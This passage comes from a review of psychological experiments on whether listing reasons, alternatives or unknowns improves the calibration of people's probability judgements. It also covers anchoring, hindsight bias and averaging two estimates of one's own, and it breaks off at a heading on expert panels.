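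One group chose an answer and gave a probability in the ordinary way. Another chose an answer and then judged each option separately. A third group chose an answer, then had to assume that the first option was true, type an explanation of why, and give a probability from 0 to 100% that it really was true. They then did the same for the second option. Like the other groups, they did not have to argue against either option.

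People who followed the ordinary procedure were the most overconfident, and people who wrote explanations were the least. But part of the difference between the two groups that judged options separately seems to be luck. The group that didn't write explanations got fewer questions right than in the earlier experiment, for no obvious reason, which made it look more overconfident. The evidence that judging options separately reduces overconfidence is therefore stronger than the evidence that writing explanations reduces it further.

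Some of the improvement also comes from arithmetic. Someone who finds a good explanation for each option might give one 90% and the other 30%. Since exactly one of them is right, the researchers divide by the total:

$$\frac{0.90}{0.90+0.30}=0.75.$$

The person never said 75%. Totals above 100% were common. In over a quarter of the cases where people gave their favourite more than 75%, they also gave the other option more than 25%. Anyone using this method outside a laboratory also has to divide by the total.

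Sieck and colleagues also tested whether people were less confident when the question was harder. They paired each right answer with either a tempting wrong answer or a less tempting one, based on the choices of about 4,000 high school students in an earlier survey. For example, one question asked which insurance covers damage to your own car in an accident you caused. The right answer is collision insurance, but 35% of the surveyed students picked liability insurance and 10.5% picked comprehensive insurance.

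People got clearly more questions right when the wrong answer was less tempting, so they should have been more confident on those questions. In the ordinary procedure, their confidence was only 0.15 standard deviations higher in the first experiment and 0.03 higher in the second. The difference was 0.67 and 0.13 when people judged the options separately, and 0.40 when they wrote explanations. Matching confidence more closely to difficulty is a more valuable improvement than lowering confidence in general, but the statistical test for it was significant only in the first experiment.

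### Listing what is missing

Walters and colleagues compared "consider the alternative" with their own instruction, "consider the unknowns". They first looked for a link between confidence and missing information in the Colorado study. Students rated each of their reasons from 1 (entirely about something known) to 7 (entirely about something unknown). For each extra point on this scale, students were about 3 percentage points less confident and about 4 percentage points less overconfident. These ratings explained much more of the variation in confidence than the balance of reasons for and against did.

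That link could easily run the other way, since people who feel unsure are more likely to mention what they don't know. Question by question, students were slightly more likely to be right when they listed more unknowns, even though they were less confident, which counts against using unknowns as a warning sign.

In their second study, Walters and colleagues therefore assigned the instructions at random. They recruited 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, to answer eight hard questions with four options each. People told to consider the alternative wrote two reasons for options they had rejected. People told to consider the unknowns listed two missing facts that would help them decide. For a question about which of four cars has the largest engine, one such fact might be whether a Mitsubishi Lancer is a sedan or an SUV.

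| Second study | Share right | Mean stated probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 37.6% | 61.1% | 23.5 points |
| Consider the alternative | 44.2% | 61.4% | 17.2 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 41.3% | 56.8% | 15.5 points |

The two instructions reduced overconfidence by similar amounts. Considering the alternative didn't change confidence, but people got more answers right, probably because some noticed that another option was better. The resulting drop in overconfidence was just short of significance. Considering the unknowns lowered confidence significantly, and the increase in right answers was small enough to be chance. People were still substantially overconfident with either instruction. Those who said 57% on average were right 41% of the time.

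A researcher who picks hard questions may pick misleading ones, so for the third study Walters and colleagues drew 45 two-option questions at random from a database of 778,169. The questions covered nine subjects, such as the calories in foods and the populations of US states. The 250 usable participants came from an online panel and had an average age of 49. Each answered ten questions in the ordinary way and then ten more under one of the two instructions.

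| Third study | Share right | Mean stated probability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider the alternative | 63.5% → 62.6% | 68.0% → 66.0% | 4.5 → 3.4 points |
| Consider the unknowns | 62.3% → 62.0% | 67.8% → 62.8% | 5.5 → 0.8 points |

When people considered the unknowns, nearly all their overconfidence disappeared. Considering the alternative had no significant effect on overconfidence, and this time it did not produce more right answers either. With two options, people may already have thought about the only alternative, whereas with four, they might have overlooked some of the other three. That would explain the difference between the studies, but nobody has tested it here.

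In the third study, considering unknowns lowered confidence more than considering alternatives did. But the difference in overconfidence, which is the measure that matters here, was not significant in either study. The ordinary questions also came first, as they had in 1980.

### Are people just taking a hint?

Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, who co-wrote the 1980 paper, raised an objection to its result in *Categorical Confidence* (Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein, 1983). People do not normally list reasons against their own answers, so when an experimenter asks them to, they may take it as a hint that they are too confident and lower their numbers without better understanding what they know.

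On a set of questions where people are overconfident, this would look like a success. If $b$ is overconfidence and a hint makes people lower every probability by $\delta$, the Brier score changes by

$$\delta^2-2\delta b.$$

Lowering confidence by $\delta$ points improves calibration whenever $\delta$ is less than twice $b$, the person's overconfidence. A 5-point cut therefore helps anyone who is more than 2.5 points overconfident, however little thought went into it. It makes calibration worse for anyone less overconfident than that, which is why Fischhoff and colleagues worried that people who had learned to lower their confidence on hard questions would become underconfident on easy ones.

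One experiment tested whether people would judge their confidence better if they thought harder about it, without any hint that they might be wrong. A total of 175 people answered 50 questions, sorted their answers into three to six piles by how sure they felt, and gave each pile a probability. This made them compare their answers with one another, but it had almost no effect on overconfidence. The groups were 11 to 14 points overconfident, about the same as people who had answered in the ordinary way. They claimed certainty less often, but were still wrong about 20% of the time when they did. Paying more attention to confidence is evidently not enough, so asking for contradicting reasons must do something else, perhaps changing how people think or hinting that they might be wrong.

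Perceptronics gives a reason to doubt that subtle hints are so powerful, since more direct advice had failed. People in earlier research had not responded even to being told that others like them were overconfident, or that they could answer 0.5 whenever they were guessing. In another experiment from the same project, a long explanation of what probabilities mean and how the researchers would judge them had no effect across 200 questions.

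But people who take the message seriously can lower their numbers mechanically. The project also tested eight academics who had studied confidence judgements and knew about overconfidence. They overcorrected on 500 general-knowledge questions and ended up underconfident.

Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein gave some people a single possible answer to judge as true or false, and gave others the same questions with a second possible answer added. A second answer should prompt people to think about how the first might be wrong, without implying that the experimenter doubts them. People who saw both answers were less overconfident and better calibrated. This fits the results of Sieck and colleagues, whose participants wrote only explanations of why options might be true. Beyth-Marom and Lichtenstein's study supports the idea that looking at alternatives changes people's thinking, but not that listing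 reasons does, since listing reasons failed to help in their study.

A hint to be less confident also cannot make people know more. In the second study by Walters and colleagues, considering the alternative raised accuracy by 6.6 points and left confidence unchanged. This rise in accuracy is therefore the best evidence that the instruction can do more than give a hint, but it is not reliable. Accuracy rose by a non-significant 4.0 points in the first 1980 experiment and by 1.5 points among those who wrote one contradicting reason in the second experiment that year. It fell by 0.9 points in the third study by Walters and colleagues.

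The argument for "consider the unknowns" depends on whether it lowers confidence only where people are overconfident. If people are just responding to a hint that they should be less confident, their confidence should fall on every subject, including those where it was not too high. Walters and colleagues divided the nine subjects in their third study into four on which people were normally overconfident, such as atomic weights and the calories in drinks, and five on which they were well calibrated or underconfident, such as distances from Kansas City and the box office takings of films. They classified the subjects using one part of the data and measured the effect using another, so that subjects that had looked overconfident only by chance would not appear to improve.

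Considering the unknowns reduced overconfidence from 15.3 to 6.8 points on the overconfident subjects. On the others, overconfidence went from −2.6 to −3.9 points, a slight and non-significant increase in underconfidence. Considering the alternative had no significant effect on either group.

The evidence that the effect was selective is weaker than it seems. Confidence fell by 5.0 points overall in this study. If the hint had lowered confidence equally on both groups of subjects without changing accuracy, overconfidence would have been 10.3 points on the overconfident subjects and −7.6 points on the others. The observed values differ noticeably from these, but the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction in overconfidence ran from 3.2 to 13.9 points on the overconfident subjects and from −4.0 to 6.2 points on the others, so both intervals include 5.0. The test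 of whether the two reductions differed gave a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Some of the apparent selectivity could also come from chance differences in accuracy, because overconfidence depends partly on how many answers are right.

In Sieck and colleagues' second experiment, by contrast, explaining why each option could be true lowered students' confidence too far, leaving them significantly underconfident on part of the quiz.

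## Experiments in which giving reasons made human judgement worse

### Explaining a single outcome

In the experiments above, people were mostly trying to work out which answer was right. In other studies, the experimenter picks an outcome and asks people to explain how it could happen. People then tend to judge that outcome more likely.

Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace the finding to a 1977 study by Lee Ross and three co-authors. People read case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something, such as commit suicide or contribute to the Peace Corps. Explaining the event made people think it was more likely, even though they knew it was hypothetical. Other researchers found the same effect for elections, sports results and people's own scores on an upcoming anagram test. In one experiment, the extra confidence was still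 there a week later.

Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and judge how well it fits the evidence. This affects which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and they neglect other possibilities. If he is right, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should raise their confidence in it, even if they write nothing down.

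In Hirt and Markman's first experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, including four answers each had given on a test of whether they preferred risky or cautious actions. Both firefighters had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the information showed no link between taking risks and success. Some students then explained why risk-taking might go with success, some why it might go with failure, and some why the two might be unrelated. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group did maths problems. Everyone then rated the real relationship from 1 (highly negative) to 13 (highly positive), with 7 meaning none, and estimated the correlation.

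| Relationship explained | Mean rating | Mean estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 8.24 | 0.32 |
| Negative only | 5.87 | −0.17 |
| No relationship only | 8.10 | 0.29 |
| Positive only | 10.12 | 0.65 |
| Two of the three (six groups) | 8.24 to 8.93 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining a negative relationship for a few minutes reversed the sign of the average estimate. Students in all the groups were about equally confident in their ratings, so those who had explained only one relationship don't seem to have noticed that doing so influenced them.

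### Explaining a second outcome

Students who explained two relationships, in either order, ended up close to the control group, so the second explanation undid the effect of the first but left them no better off than students who wrote none. The experiment also measured only a shift in belief. The question was about firefighters in general, and the researchers had no correct figure to compare the answers with, so they couldn't establish whether the control group's 0.32 was too high, although it looks too high for information that showed no relationship.

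The second explanation did not have to be the opposite of the first. Students who explained a positive relationship and then no relationship gave similar ratings to those who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship, so they were not simply averaging the two. When justifying their ratings, students who had explained one relationship mentioned an average of 1.29 possible relationships, compared with 1.55 in the control group and 1.58 among students who had explained two. Explaining a single outcome seems to stop people from thinking of alternatives that would otherwise occur to them.

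In Hirt and Markman's second experiment, 548 students read about an upcoming game between two fictional high school football teams, Norwood and Medway. Students who explained a convincing win for one team rated its chances higher than the control group did. Those who also explained a second result did not rate the team's chances significantly higher than the control group did, even when the second result was a narrow win for the same team. The facts they remembered still favoured that team more than those the control group remembered. In a third experiment, the benefit of explaining an alternative depended on how plausible people found it.

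The basic effect of explaining one outcome appears in many studies. Tešić and Hahn still call it a consistent finding in a much later paper, but the three works they cite for it date from 1991 to 2006, before large preregistered replications became common in psychology.

### Asking for many objections

The ease-of-recall account described earlier implies that asking people for too many objections could backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) tested this in *When Debiasing Backfires* on hindsight bias, people's tendency to believe, once they know the outcome, that they would have expected it. They did not measure calibration.

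Students read about the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told that the British won, some that the Gurkhas won, and a control group was not told who won. Most of those who were told the winner then had to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won. In the first experiment, 56 students judged the probability that the other side could have won. In the second, 79 students estimated the probability they would have given to the reported result if they had not been told who won. The table gives all the answers as probabilities of the reported result or, for the control groups, of a victory by one side or the other.

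| Group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No ending given | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| Ending given, no thoughts listed | not tested | 58.2% |
| Ending given, two thoughts requested | 55.3% | 54.3% |
| Ending given, ten thoughts requested | 75.9% | 68.0% |

Asking students for ten thoughts made their hindsight bias worse. They averaged about seven thoughts in the first experiment and nine in the second, so they had more arguments for the other side than the students who wrote two, yet they thought its victory less likely. In the second experiment they also found the task harder, and the harder students found it, the more likely they thought the reported result was. Sanna and colleagues conclude that people took the difficulty as a sign that the war could hardly have gone differently. The evidence that writing two thoughts helps is weak, because the fall from 58.2% to 54.3% was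 not significant.

There are good reasons to distrust these results. Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in May 2012 after questions about his work, and journals had retracted eight of his papers by January 2013, according to Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* (2013). The eighth was about feelings of ease, and its data were invalid according to the retraction notice. Retraction Watch's *Invalid data prompt retraction of another paper from psychologist Sanna* (2012) concerns a paper from 2003, so the problems went back at least that far. The 2002 paper on the Gurkha war was not among those retracted.

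The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack compared Sanna's unretracted results with other researchers' in *Aber bitte ohne Sanna* (2021), a post on his blog Replication Index. All nine effects he examined from Sanna's papers were larger than one standard deviation, and chance was very unlikely to explain why they were so much larger than everyone else's. Norbert Schwarz, Sanna's co-author, replied that he had not been present when the experiments were run but saw no reason to doubt that the pattern would replicate. Two other papers, *Debiasing the hindsight bias* and *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, report the same backfire, but Sanna was first author of both, so neither independently confirms it.

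The theory behind the experiment goes back to a 1991 study by Schwarz and others. People who had to recall 12 examples of their own assertive behaviour rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. In *Does Ease Mediate the Ease-of-Retrieval Effect?* (2017), Weingarten and Hutchinson combined 263 studies that asked people for few or many examples. They found a medium-sized effect on average, but estimated that publication bias could account for up to a third of it. In *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), Schimmack argues that publication bias can explain the whole effect.

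In a more direct test of how reasons affect confidence, Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer (2021, *Investigating the ease-of-retrieval effect in an eyewitness context*) had 343 people identify a suspect and varied how many reasons each had to give for the choice. The number of reasons had no effect on confidence. Two further studies of eyewitness memory also found no effect, and an attempt to repeat the 1991 experiment with 661 people did not reproduce its result. In three of these four studies, people found the longer task harder, but their judgements didn't change. There is therefore little reliable evidence that ten objections work worse than two.

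### Reasons that are easy to put into words

Neither of these lines of research checked people's probabilities against the truth. A 1999 study by the psychologists Halberstadt and Levine asked self-described basketball experts to predict games and measured their accuracy. *Basketball Knowledge Considered Harmful*, a chapter in a guide to predicting the American college basketball tournament, describes the study. The games came from the round of 16 in the 1995 and 1996 tournaments. One group had to analyse each game and list three reasons for their prediction, while the other had to avoid analysis and go with their gut feelings.

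The group that listed reasons picked 65.2% of the winners, and the group that relied on intuition picked 70.4%. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to less than half a game per person in a round of eight games. Betting odds did better than either group, at 78.1%.

The study covered only 16 games over the two years, so a few upsets could have decided which group looked better. The comparison group was told not to analyse the games, so the experiment does not show how well people would have done without instructions. The study scored picks of winners, so it did not measure calibration.

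Halberstadt and Levine suggest that listing reasons brings specific facts to mind, which people then give too much weight relative to a team's overall record. A 2001 study by Tina Kiesler and co-authors fits this explanation. Fans who scored highest on a basketball knowledge test were the worst at picking winners, and their reasons suggested that they relied on detailed knowledge when they should have relied on past results. The study compared people with different levels of knowledge, so it does not show that writing reasons caused the mistakes.

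In the best-known experiment on analysing reasons, *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that trained experts had already ranked. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the other half wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation between the students' rankings and the experts' was 0.55 for those who wrote about their subject and 0.11 for those who analysed the jams. Wilson and Schooler argue that people focus on qualities that are easy to name, such as chunkiness, even if those qualities had little to do with their first reaction.

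Wilson and Schooler found a similar result with 243 students choosing college courses. Students who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion, and so did students who evaluated every feature of every course. Evaluating every feature seems to have made the students' opinions more moderate, so they saw less difference between the courses, which in a forecast would mean worse discrimination.

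But agreement with experts is only a rough proxy for accuracy when the question is what someone likes. Wilson acknowledged part of this problem in a later paper (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), noting that attitudes could become better informed after people think about their reasons.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* raises two more doubts about the jam study. Students may have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written, because they expected the experimenters to check for consistency. Most had also tasted all five jams before explaining their opinions of any, so they may have mixed them up. Five students in an early version gave reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to be conclusive.

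Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues later made the bolder claim that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought. In one of their experiments, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. Other researchers then tested almost 400 people and found no advantage from distraction. This result weakens the general case that thinking makes decisions worse, but it doesn't refute the jam study, in which people wrote down reasons.

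### Imagining many futures

Tetlock found that considering alternatives can also make judgement worse. In a 2001 study with Richard Ned Lebow, experts estimated how likely the 1962 Cuban missile crisis had been, on each day, to end peacefully or violently. Thirty-four of them first divided the violent endings into more specific ones, by whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean, whether more than 100 people died and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. They thought a violent ending had remained possible until later in the crisis than experts who had not done this exercise did.

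The study measured a change in belief rather than accuracy, because nobody can check how likely war was. Raising the probability of war could be a useful correction for hindsight bias, since everyone knew the crisis had ended peacefully. But support theory predicts that specific descriptions will raise a probability whether or not it was too low.

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* describes similar exercises about the future. Experts imagined several detailed futures for Canada or Japan, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The problem was worse among foxes, Tetlock's term for experts who draw on many different ideas, than among hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea.

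Probabilities that add up to more than 100% must be wrong somewhere, even before anyone knows what will happen. If $n$ possible futures cover every case without overlap, and their probabilities add up to $1+e$, subtracting $e/n$ from each lowers the total squared error by

$$\frac{e^2}{n},$$

whichever future occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives three futures probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. These add up to 1.3, and subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The total squared error falls by 0.03, or 0.01 per future. This is a small gain, and making the probabilities add up to 1 does not correct a forecaster who has favoured the wrong future.

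The size of the inflation also varies between studies. In Hill's study of search planners, it was only 3 points.

### When reasons harm and when they help

One-sided reasons seem to do the most harm to people who have not yet made up their minds. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers had already chosen an answer, and writing a reason that supported it made almost no difference. Hirt and Markman's students started with much weaker opinions, and explaining the side they were given changed their judgements a lot.

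People who are committed to a view have more to gain from considering alternatives, but they may not change their minds enough. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that when events surprised them, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by only about 19% as much as probability theory required, compared with 59% for foxes. Foxes' openness helps them learn from events, but it may also make them more easily swayed by scenarios they have only imagined.

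Considering both sides helps most when people must lower the probability of one outcome to raise that of another. In Hirt and Markman's football experiment, students rated the game on a single scale from a certain Norwood win to a certain Medway win, so any reason to favour one team counted against the other. Tetlock's experts gave each future its own probability, so they could raise one without lowering the rest.

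The number of reasons probably matters less. Koriat and colleagues' volunteers wrote roughly three reasons per question and became better calibrated, while Halberstadt and Levine's basketball fans wrote three per game and picked fewer winners. The tasks differ too much for a firm comparison, but the volunteers had to consider both answers, whereas the fans only had to justify their own predictions. The fans could also have relied on the teams' records, while the volunteers had no such record for questions like whether the Sabines lived in ancient India or ancient Rome.

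## Experiments on whether people should give reasons before or after the number

Most experiments on listing reasons compare people who write reasons with people who write none, so they cannot show whether order matters. In a direct test, everyone would be asked for the same reasons. One group would write them before stating a probability, and another would write them afterwards and could then revise the probability. Only a few studies resemble this design, and each lacks some part of it.

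### Choosing an answer first

Koriat and colleagues looked into order because two of their own results differed. Calibration had improved when people filled in the table of reasons before choosing an answer, but it had not improved significantly when they wrote one reason of each kind after choosing. Perhaps choosing first had made the reasons less useful.

Koriat and colleagues recruited another 44 people to test whether the order mattered. After 35 ordinary questions, these people answered 30 more for which they wrote one reason in favour of each possible answer, then chose an answer, then gave a probability. Their calibration was no better than on the ordinary questions, and the researchers concluded that the order made no appreciable difference.

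That conclusion is narrower than it seems. In both versions, people gave reasons before the probability, and only the point at which they chose an answer changed. The researchers also tested the new order, with the answer chosen first, only with the pair of reasons, which had made little difference in the old order. They did not test it with the full table, which had worked.

People may also have chosen silently before writing, as Koriat and colleagues conceded, and even a slight preference might influence the reasons they then gave. Simon (2004) describes an earlier experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which changing one piece of information led more people to decide for the side it favoured. The change also shifted their views on all the other points in the case, including points nearly unrelated to it. If a preference affects other judgements in this way, telling people to write reasons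 before choosing may do little to change how they think.

### Lawyers' predictions about their own cases

The closest study to a direct comparison is *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), in which Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked American trial lawyers to each pick a case due for trial within 6 to 12 months. The lawyers named the minimum result they would count as a win and estimated their probability of achieving at least that. The researchers phoned them after the case to learn the outcome. The 481 lawyers in the final sample, from 44 states, gave an average probability of 64.3% but reached their goal in 56.8% of cases, so they were overconfident by 7.5 points.

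The researchers randomly assigned some of the lawyers to say why they might fail before giving a probability. The final sample included 212 of these lawyers and 269 in the comparison group. The average probability was 64.3% in both groups. Given the group sizes and how much the lawyers varied, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.7 points either way. Giving reasons first could have removed up to half of the overconfidence without showing up in the study, but it is unlikely to have removed all of it.

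The comparison group combined lawyers interviewed by phone, who gave their reasons after the probability, with lawyers who filled in a questionnaire at a training seminar and gave no reasons, because the researchers could not stop people from reading ahead on paper. Of the 274 lawyers who gave at least one reason, 194 were in the reasons-first group. So only about 80 lawyers in the comparison group gave reasons after the number, and Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues did not analyse them separately.

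Despite this flaw, the mixed group is a reasonable baseline for testing whether giving reasons first changes the number. Lawyers on the phone presumably did not know that a request for reasons was coming, so the request should not have affected their numbers. The flaw matters more for whether lawyers would have improved their numbers by writing reasons afterwards and revising, which the study does not test.

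Another 18 lawyers in the reasons-first group gave no reason why they might fail. The researchers rightly kept them in the group, since dropping such lawyers from only one side would have biased the comparison. They made up 8% of the group, too few to have hidden a large effect.

Only 56% of the 859 lawyers who completed the study's first interview were in the final sample, mostly because courts postponed trials until after the study ended. Asking for reasons almost certainly didn't cause the postponements, but cases that finish on time may differ from other cases, so the 56.8% success rate may not be typical.

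The calibration of the two groups differed only among lawyers who gave probabilities below 45%. In that range, the comparison group was far too pessimistic, while the 27 lawyers who had given reasons first were well calibrated. Thinking about failure is unlikely to make people less pessimistic, and the figures suggest that it didn't. The average probability in this range was 27.8% with reasons and 26.4% without, so the difference in calibration came from how often the lawyers reached their goals. Luck is the most likely explanation, because a success rate from 27 cases has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way.

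Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues suggest that the reasons made so little difference because lawyers are too invested in their real cases. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people who had to argue one side of a made-up case became less biased when they thought about its weaknesses. The content of the reasons may also matter. Most concerned the facts of the case, the judge and jury, or the witnesses, and only 3.2% mentioned the skill or preparation of either side's lawyer. Trial lawyers have also probably gone over the weak points of a case many times already, so having to list them would add little.

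Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues also suggest that the lawyers had anchored on the result they wanted. Everyone in the study named a goal first, so even those who gave reasons before a probability began with a favourable outcome in mind.

### What a first number does to later reasons

The main theoretical argument for putting reasons first is based on anchoring. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler and Strack (2000) favour the explanation that considering a number makes people think of facts that agree with it. Earlier researchers had failed to reduce anchoring by offering prizes for accuracy, or even by warning people about the bias and its direction. On Mussweiler and Strack's account, people need to recall facts that do not fit the number to overcome the bias.

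In the first experiment, an experimenter posing as a customer showed a ten-year-old Opel to 60 mechanics and dealers at garages and car dealerships. He mentioned his own guess of its value, either 2,800 or 5,000 German marks, and asked what the car was worth. He also told half of them that a friend thought his guess was too high (or too low), and asked for reasons against it.

| Customer's guess | Estimate without arguments | Estimate after arguments against the guess |
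|---|---|---|
| 5,000 marks | 3,563 marks | 3,130 marks |
| 2,800 marks | 2,520 marks | 2,783 marks |

Arguing against the guess reduced its influence by two-thirds, from a gap of 1,043 marks to 347. The friend's opinion may have caused part of this reduction, though, because it showed the mechanics which way to adjust their estimates. A smaller gap also did not always mean a better estimate. An independent expert had said the car would fetch 3,300 marks from a dealer and cost 4,500 to buy from one. Arguing against the high guess moved the average estimate from inside that range to below it.

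The second experiment used probabilities. Thirty-one students in Würzburg first said whether the chance of Chancellor Helmut Kohl winning the next German election was higher or lower than a number, either 20% or 80%. The researchers told them that a device like a wheel of fortune had picked the number. Before giving their own probability, some students wrote three arguments that Kohl would win, some wrote three that he would not, and some wrote none. They did the same for the chance that the opposition politician Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated as a candidate. The table gives their answers in standard deviations above or below the average.

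| Number shown first | No arguments | Three arguments for | Three arguments against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.37 | 0.89 | −0.26 |
| 20% | −0.39 | 0.12 | −0.67 |

The arguments moved students' estimates up or down by about half a standard deviation, in addition to the anchor's effect. When the arguments agreed with the anchor, the two effects added up. Students who saw 80% and argued for the event gave estimates 1.56 standard deviations higher than those who saw 20% and argued against it, about twice the gap between the 80% and 20% groups that wrote no arguments. When the arguments opposed the anchor, the effects roughly cancelled out.

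These figures are imprecise because each group had only about ten students, but the pattern is directly relevant to judgements where people give the number first. If they then write mostly reasons that support the number, they may become more attached to it than if they had written nothing. Writing reasons against it should weaken that attachment.

Mussweiler and Strack describe a similar result that Chapman and Johnson reported in 1999. People compared the chance of a Republican winning the next US presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number. The digits influenced the estimates of people who then wrote no reason or a reason that agreed with the digits, but had no significant influence on the estimates of people who wrote a reason that disagreed.

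In all these experiments, however, people were given the number, and most of the numbers were deliberately uninformative. A forecaster's own first number normally reflects some knowledge, and staying close to it may be sensible. Mussweiler and Strack note that considering the opposite can make an accurate judgement worse if people correct for an influence that was never there. So the experiments show that a number can affect later judgement, but not that forecasters would do better to avoid stating one first.

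### Which side comes first

People who write reasons before a number still have to start with one side. Hoch (1984) had people write reasons why a future event might happen and reasons why it might not. According to Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006), the side they thought about first had more influence on their judgements. The usual explanation is that thinking of reasons for one side makes it harder to recall reasons for the other.

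Engel, Glöckner and Timme (2017), in *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, study the order of evidence in criminal trials. They point out that people tend to resolve conflicting evidence into a coherent picture, which could give extra weight to what they heard first or last, although ideally the order would not matter.

In 1980, Koriat and colleagues doubted that asking for the contradicting reason first would help, because people could still think of the supporting one first. Hoch's result suggests that it might help, at least for forecasts, where people do not have to pick an answer before they start. Someone who leans towards "yes" could begin with the reasons for "no". In a group, half the members could start with the reasons for "yes" and half with the reasons for "no", so that the effects of order would largely cancel out in the average.

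### Giving a number, arguing against it and giving another

A first number can also be useful because it can be averaged with a later one. In *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, Herzog and Hertwig (2009) had people make an estimate, think about why it might be wrong, make a second estimate and average the two. This method, which they call dialectical bootstrapping, can work even if the second estimate is no better than the first, as long as the two are wrong in different ways.

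Suppose the first estimate is too high by $e$. The average of the two estimates is closer to the truth than the first one if the error of the second, $e_2$, satisfies

$$\left|\frac{e+e_2}{2}\right|<e,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad -3e<e_2<e.$$

If something happened in 1750 and the first guess is 1770, averaging that guess with any second guess between 1690 and 1770 reduces the error. A second guess of 1710 is off by 40 years, twice as much as the first, but the average of the two is 1740, which is off by only 10.

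The same rule applies to probabilities, with the true long-run frequency in place of the date. For events that happen 75% of the time, a first number of 0.90 is 0.15 too high. Averaging it with any second number between 0.30 and 0.90 improves the expected Brier score. An overconfident forecaster can therefore overreact to the objections and still improve the expected score. But if the first number was exactly right, any change makes the expected score worse.

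Herzog and Hertwig tested the method on 101 students in Basel, who estimated the dates of 40 historical events. Half of the students then saw their first estimates again. They had to assume that each was wrong, think of a few reasons why, decide whether it was too high or too low, and make a second estimate. The other students estimated again without seeing their first answers.

| First estimate averaged with | Reduction in error | Share of pairs on opposite sides of the true date |
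|---|---|---|
| A second guess without instructions | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| A second guess after considering why the first was wrong | 4.1% | 13.6% |
| Another student's first estimate | 7.1% | 17.6% |

By this measure, arguing against oneself helped about half as much as asking someone else. The gain came from averaging the two estimates, since the second was not reliably better than the first. About a quarter of the students who followed the instructions became less accurate. The two groups also had different incentives, because those who argued against their first answer competed for a prize based on the better of their two estimates. The researchers therefore gave another 50 students the same incentive without the instructions, and those students' error fell by only 0.7%.

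White and Antonakis, in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, then reanalysed the data and found no benefit from the instructions. They noticed that students who simply guessed again repeated their first answer 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those who had to argue against it. Herzog and Hertwig had used each student's median improvement, in which an unchanged answer counts as zero.

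Suppose averaging makes 18 of a student's 40 answers better, makes 14 worse and leaves 8 unchanged because the student gave the same answer twice. The median improvement is zero, even though more answers got better than got worse. Without the 8 unchanged answers, the median would be positive. Repeating answers can therefore make a student seem to gain nothing from averaging.

White and Antonakis instead compared each student's median error before and after averaging. On average, this error fell by 5.1 years in both groups, from 130.9 to 125.8 among students who had considered why they were wrong and from 130.5 to 125.4 among those who had just guessed again. It also fell by 5.1 years among the 50 additional students.

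Herzog and Hertwig (2013), in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, accepted that the advantage of their instructions depends on how accuracy is measured. They defended their own measure because people are reluctant to change their answers, and the instructions are meant to overcome that reluctance. The instructions do this, but if people mostly repeat the answers they cannot improve, making them change those answers does not improve accuracy. Averaging two guesses reduced the error by about 4% on White and Antonakis's measure, and it remains unclear whether the reasons added anything.

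Herzog and Hertwig also mention a study of forecasts, in which people predicted the 2007 Swiss parliamentary election twice, once from their own point of view and once from that of someone unlike themselves. Averaging the two predictions produced gains similar to those for historical dates. Vul and Pashler found in 2008 that averaging two guesses helped more when people made the second one three weeks later, perhaps because they had partly forgotten the first.

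People also have to average the two numbers, which they may not do unprompted. *Think Twice and Then* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) examined when people combine their two estimates and when they try to pick the better one. Someone who writes down objections and then keeps whichever number feels right may lose the benefit of making two estimates.

### How much the evidence says about order

There is too little evidence to say with much confidence whether people should give reasons before or after the number. The lawyer study suggests that writing reasons first is unlikely to help much, at least for professionals who know their cases well. Anchoring is a good reason to be careful with a number that comes from someone else. It is less certain that people are anchored by their own number, and if they write it down, they can average it with a later one.

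A direct test would also have to be large. The lawyers' results imply that the gap between a stated probability and the outcome (0 or 100%) had a standard deviation of about 49 points. If each group predicted different cases, as the lawyers did, researchers would need about 4,200 cases per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in overconfidence. They would need far fewer if both groups predicted the same cases, because luck in the outcomes would then affect both groups equally.

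## Professional analysts, expert panels and forecasting tournaments

### Expert panels

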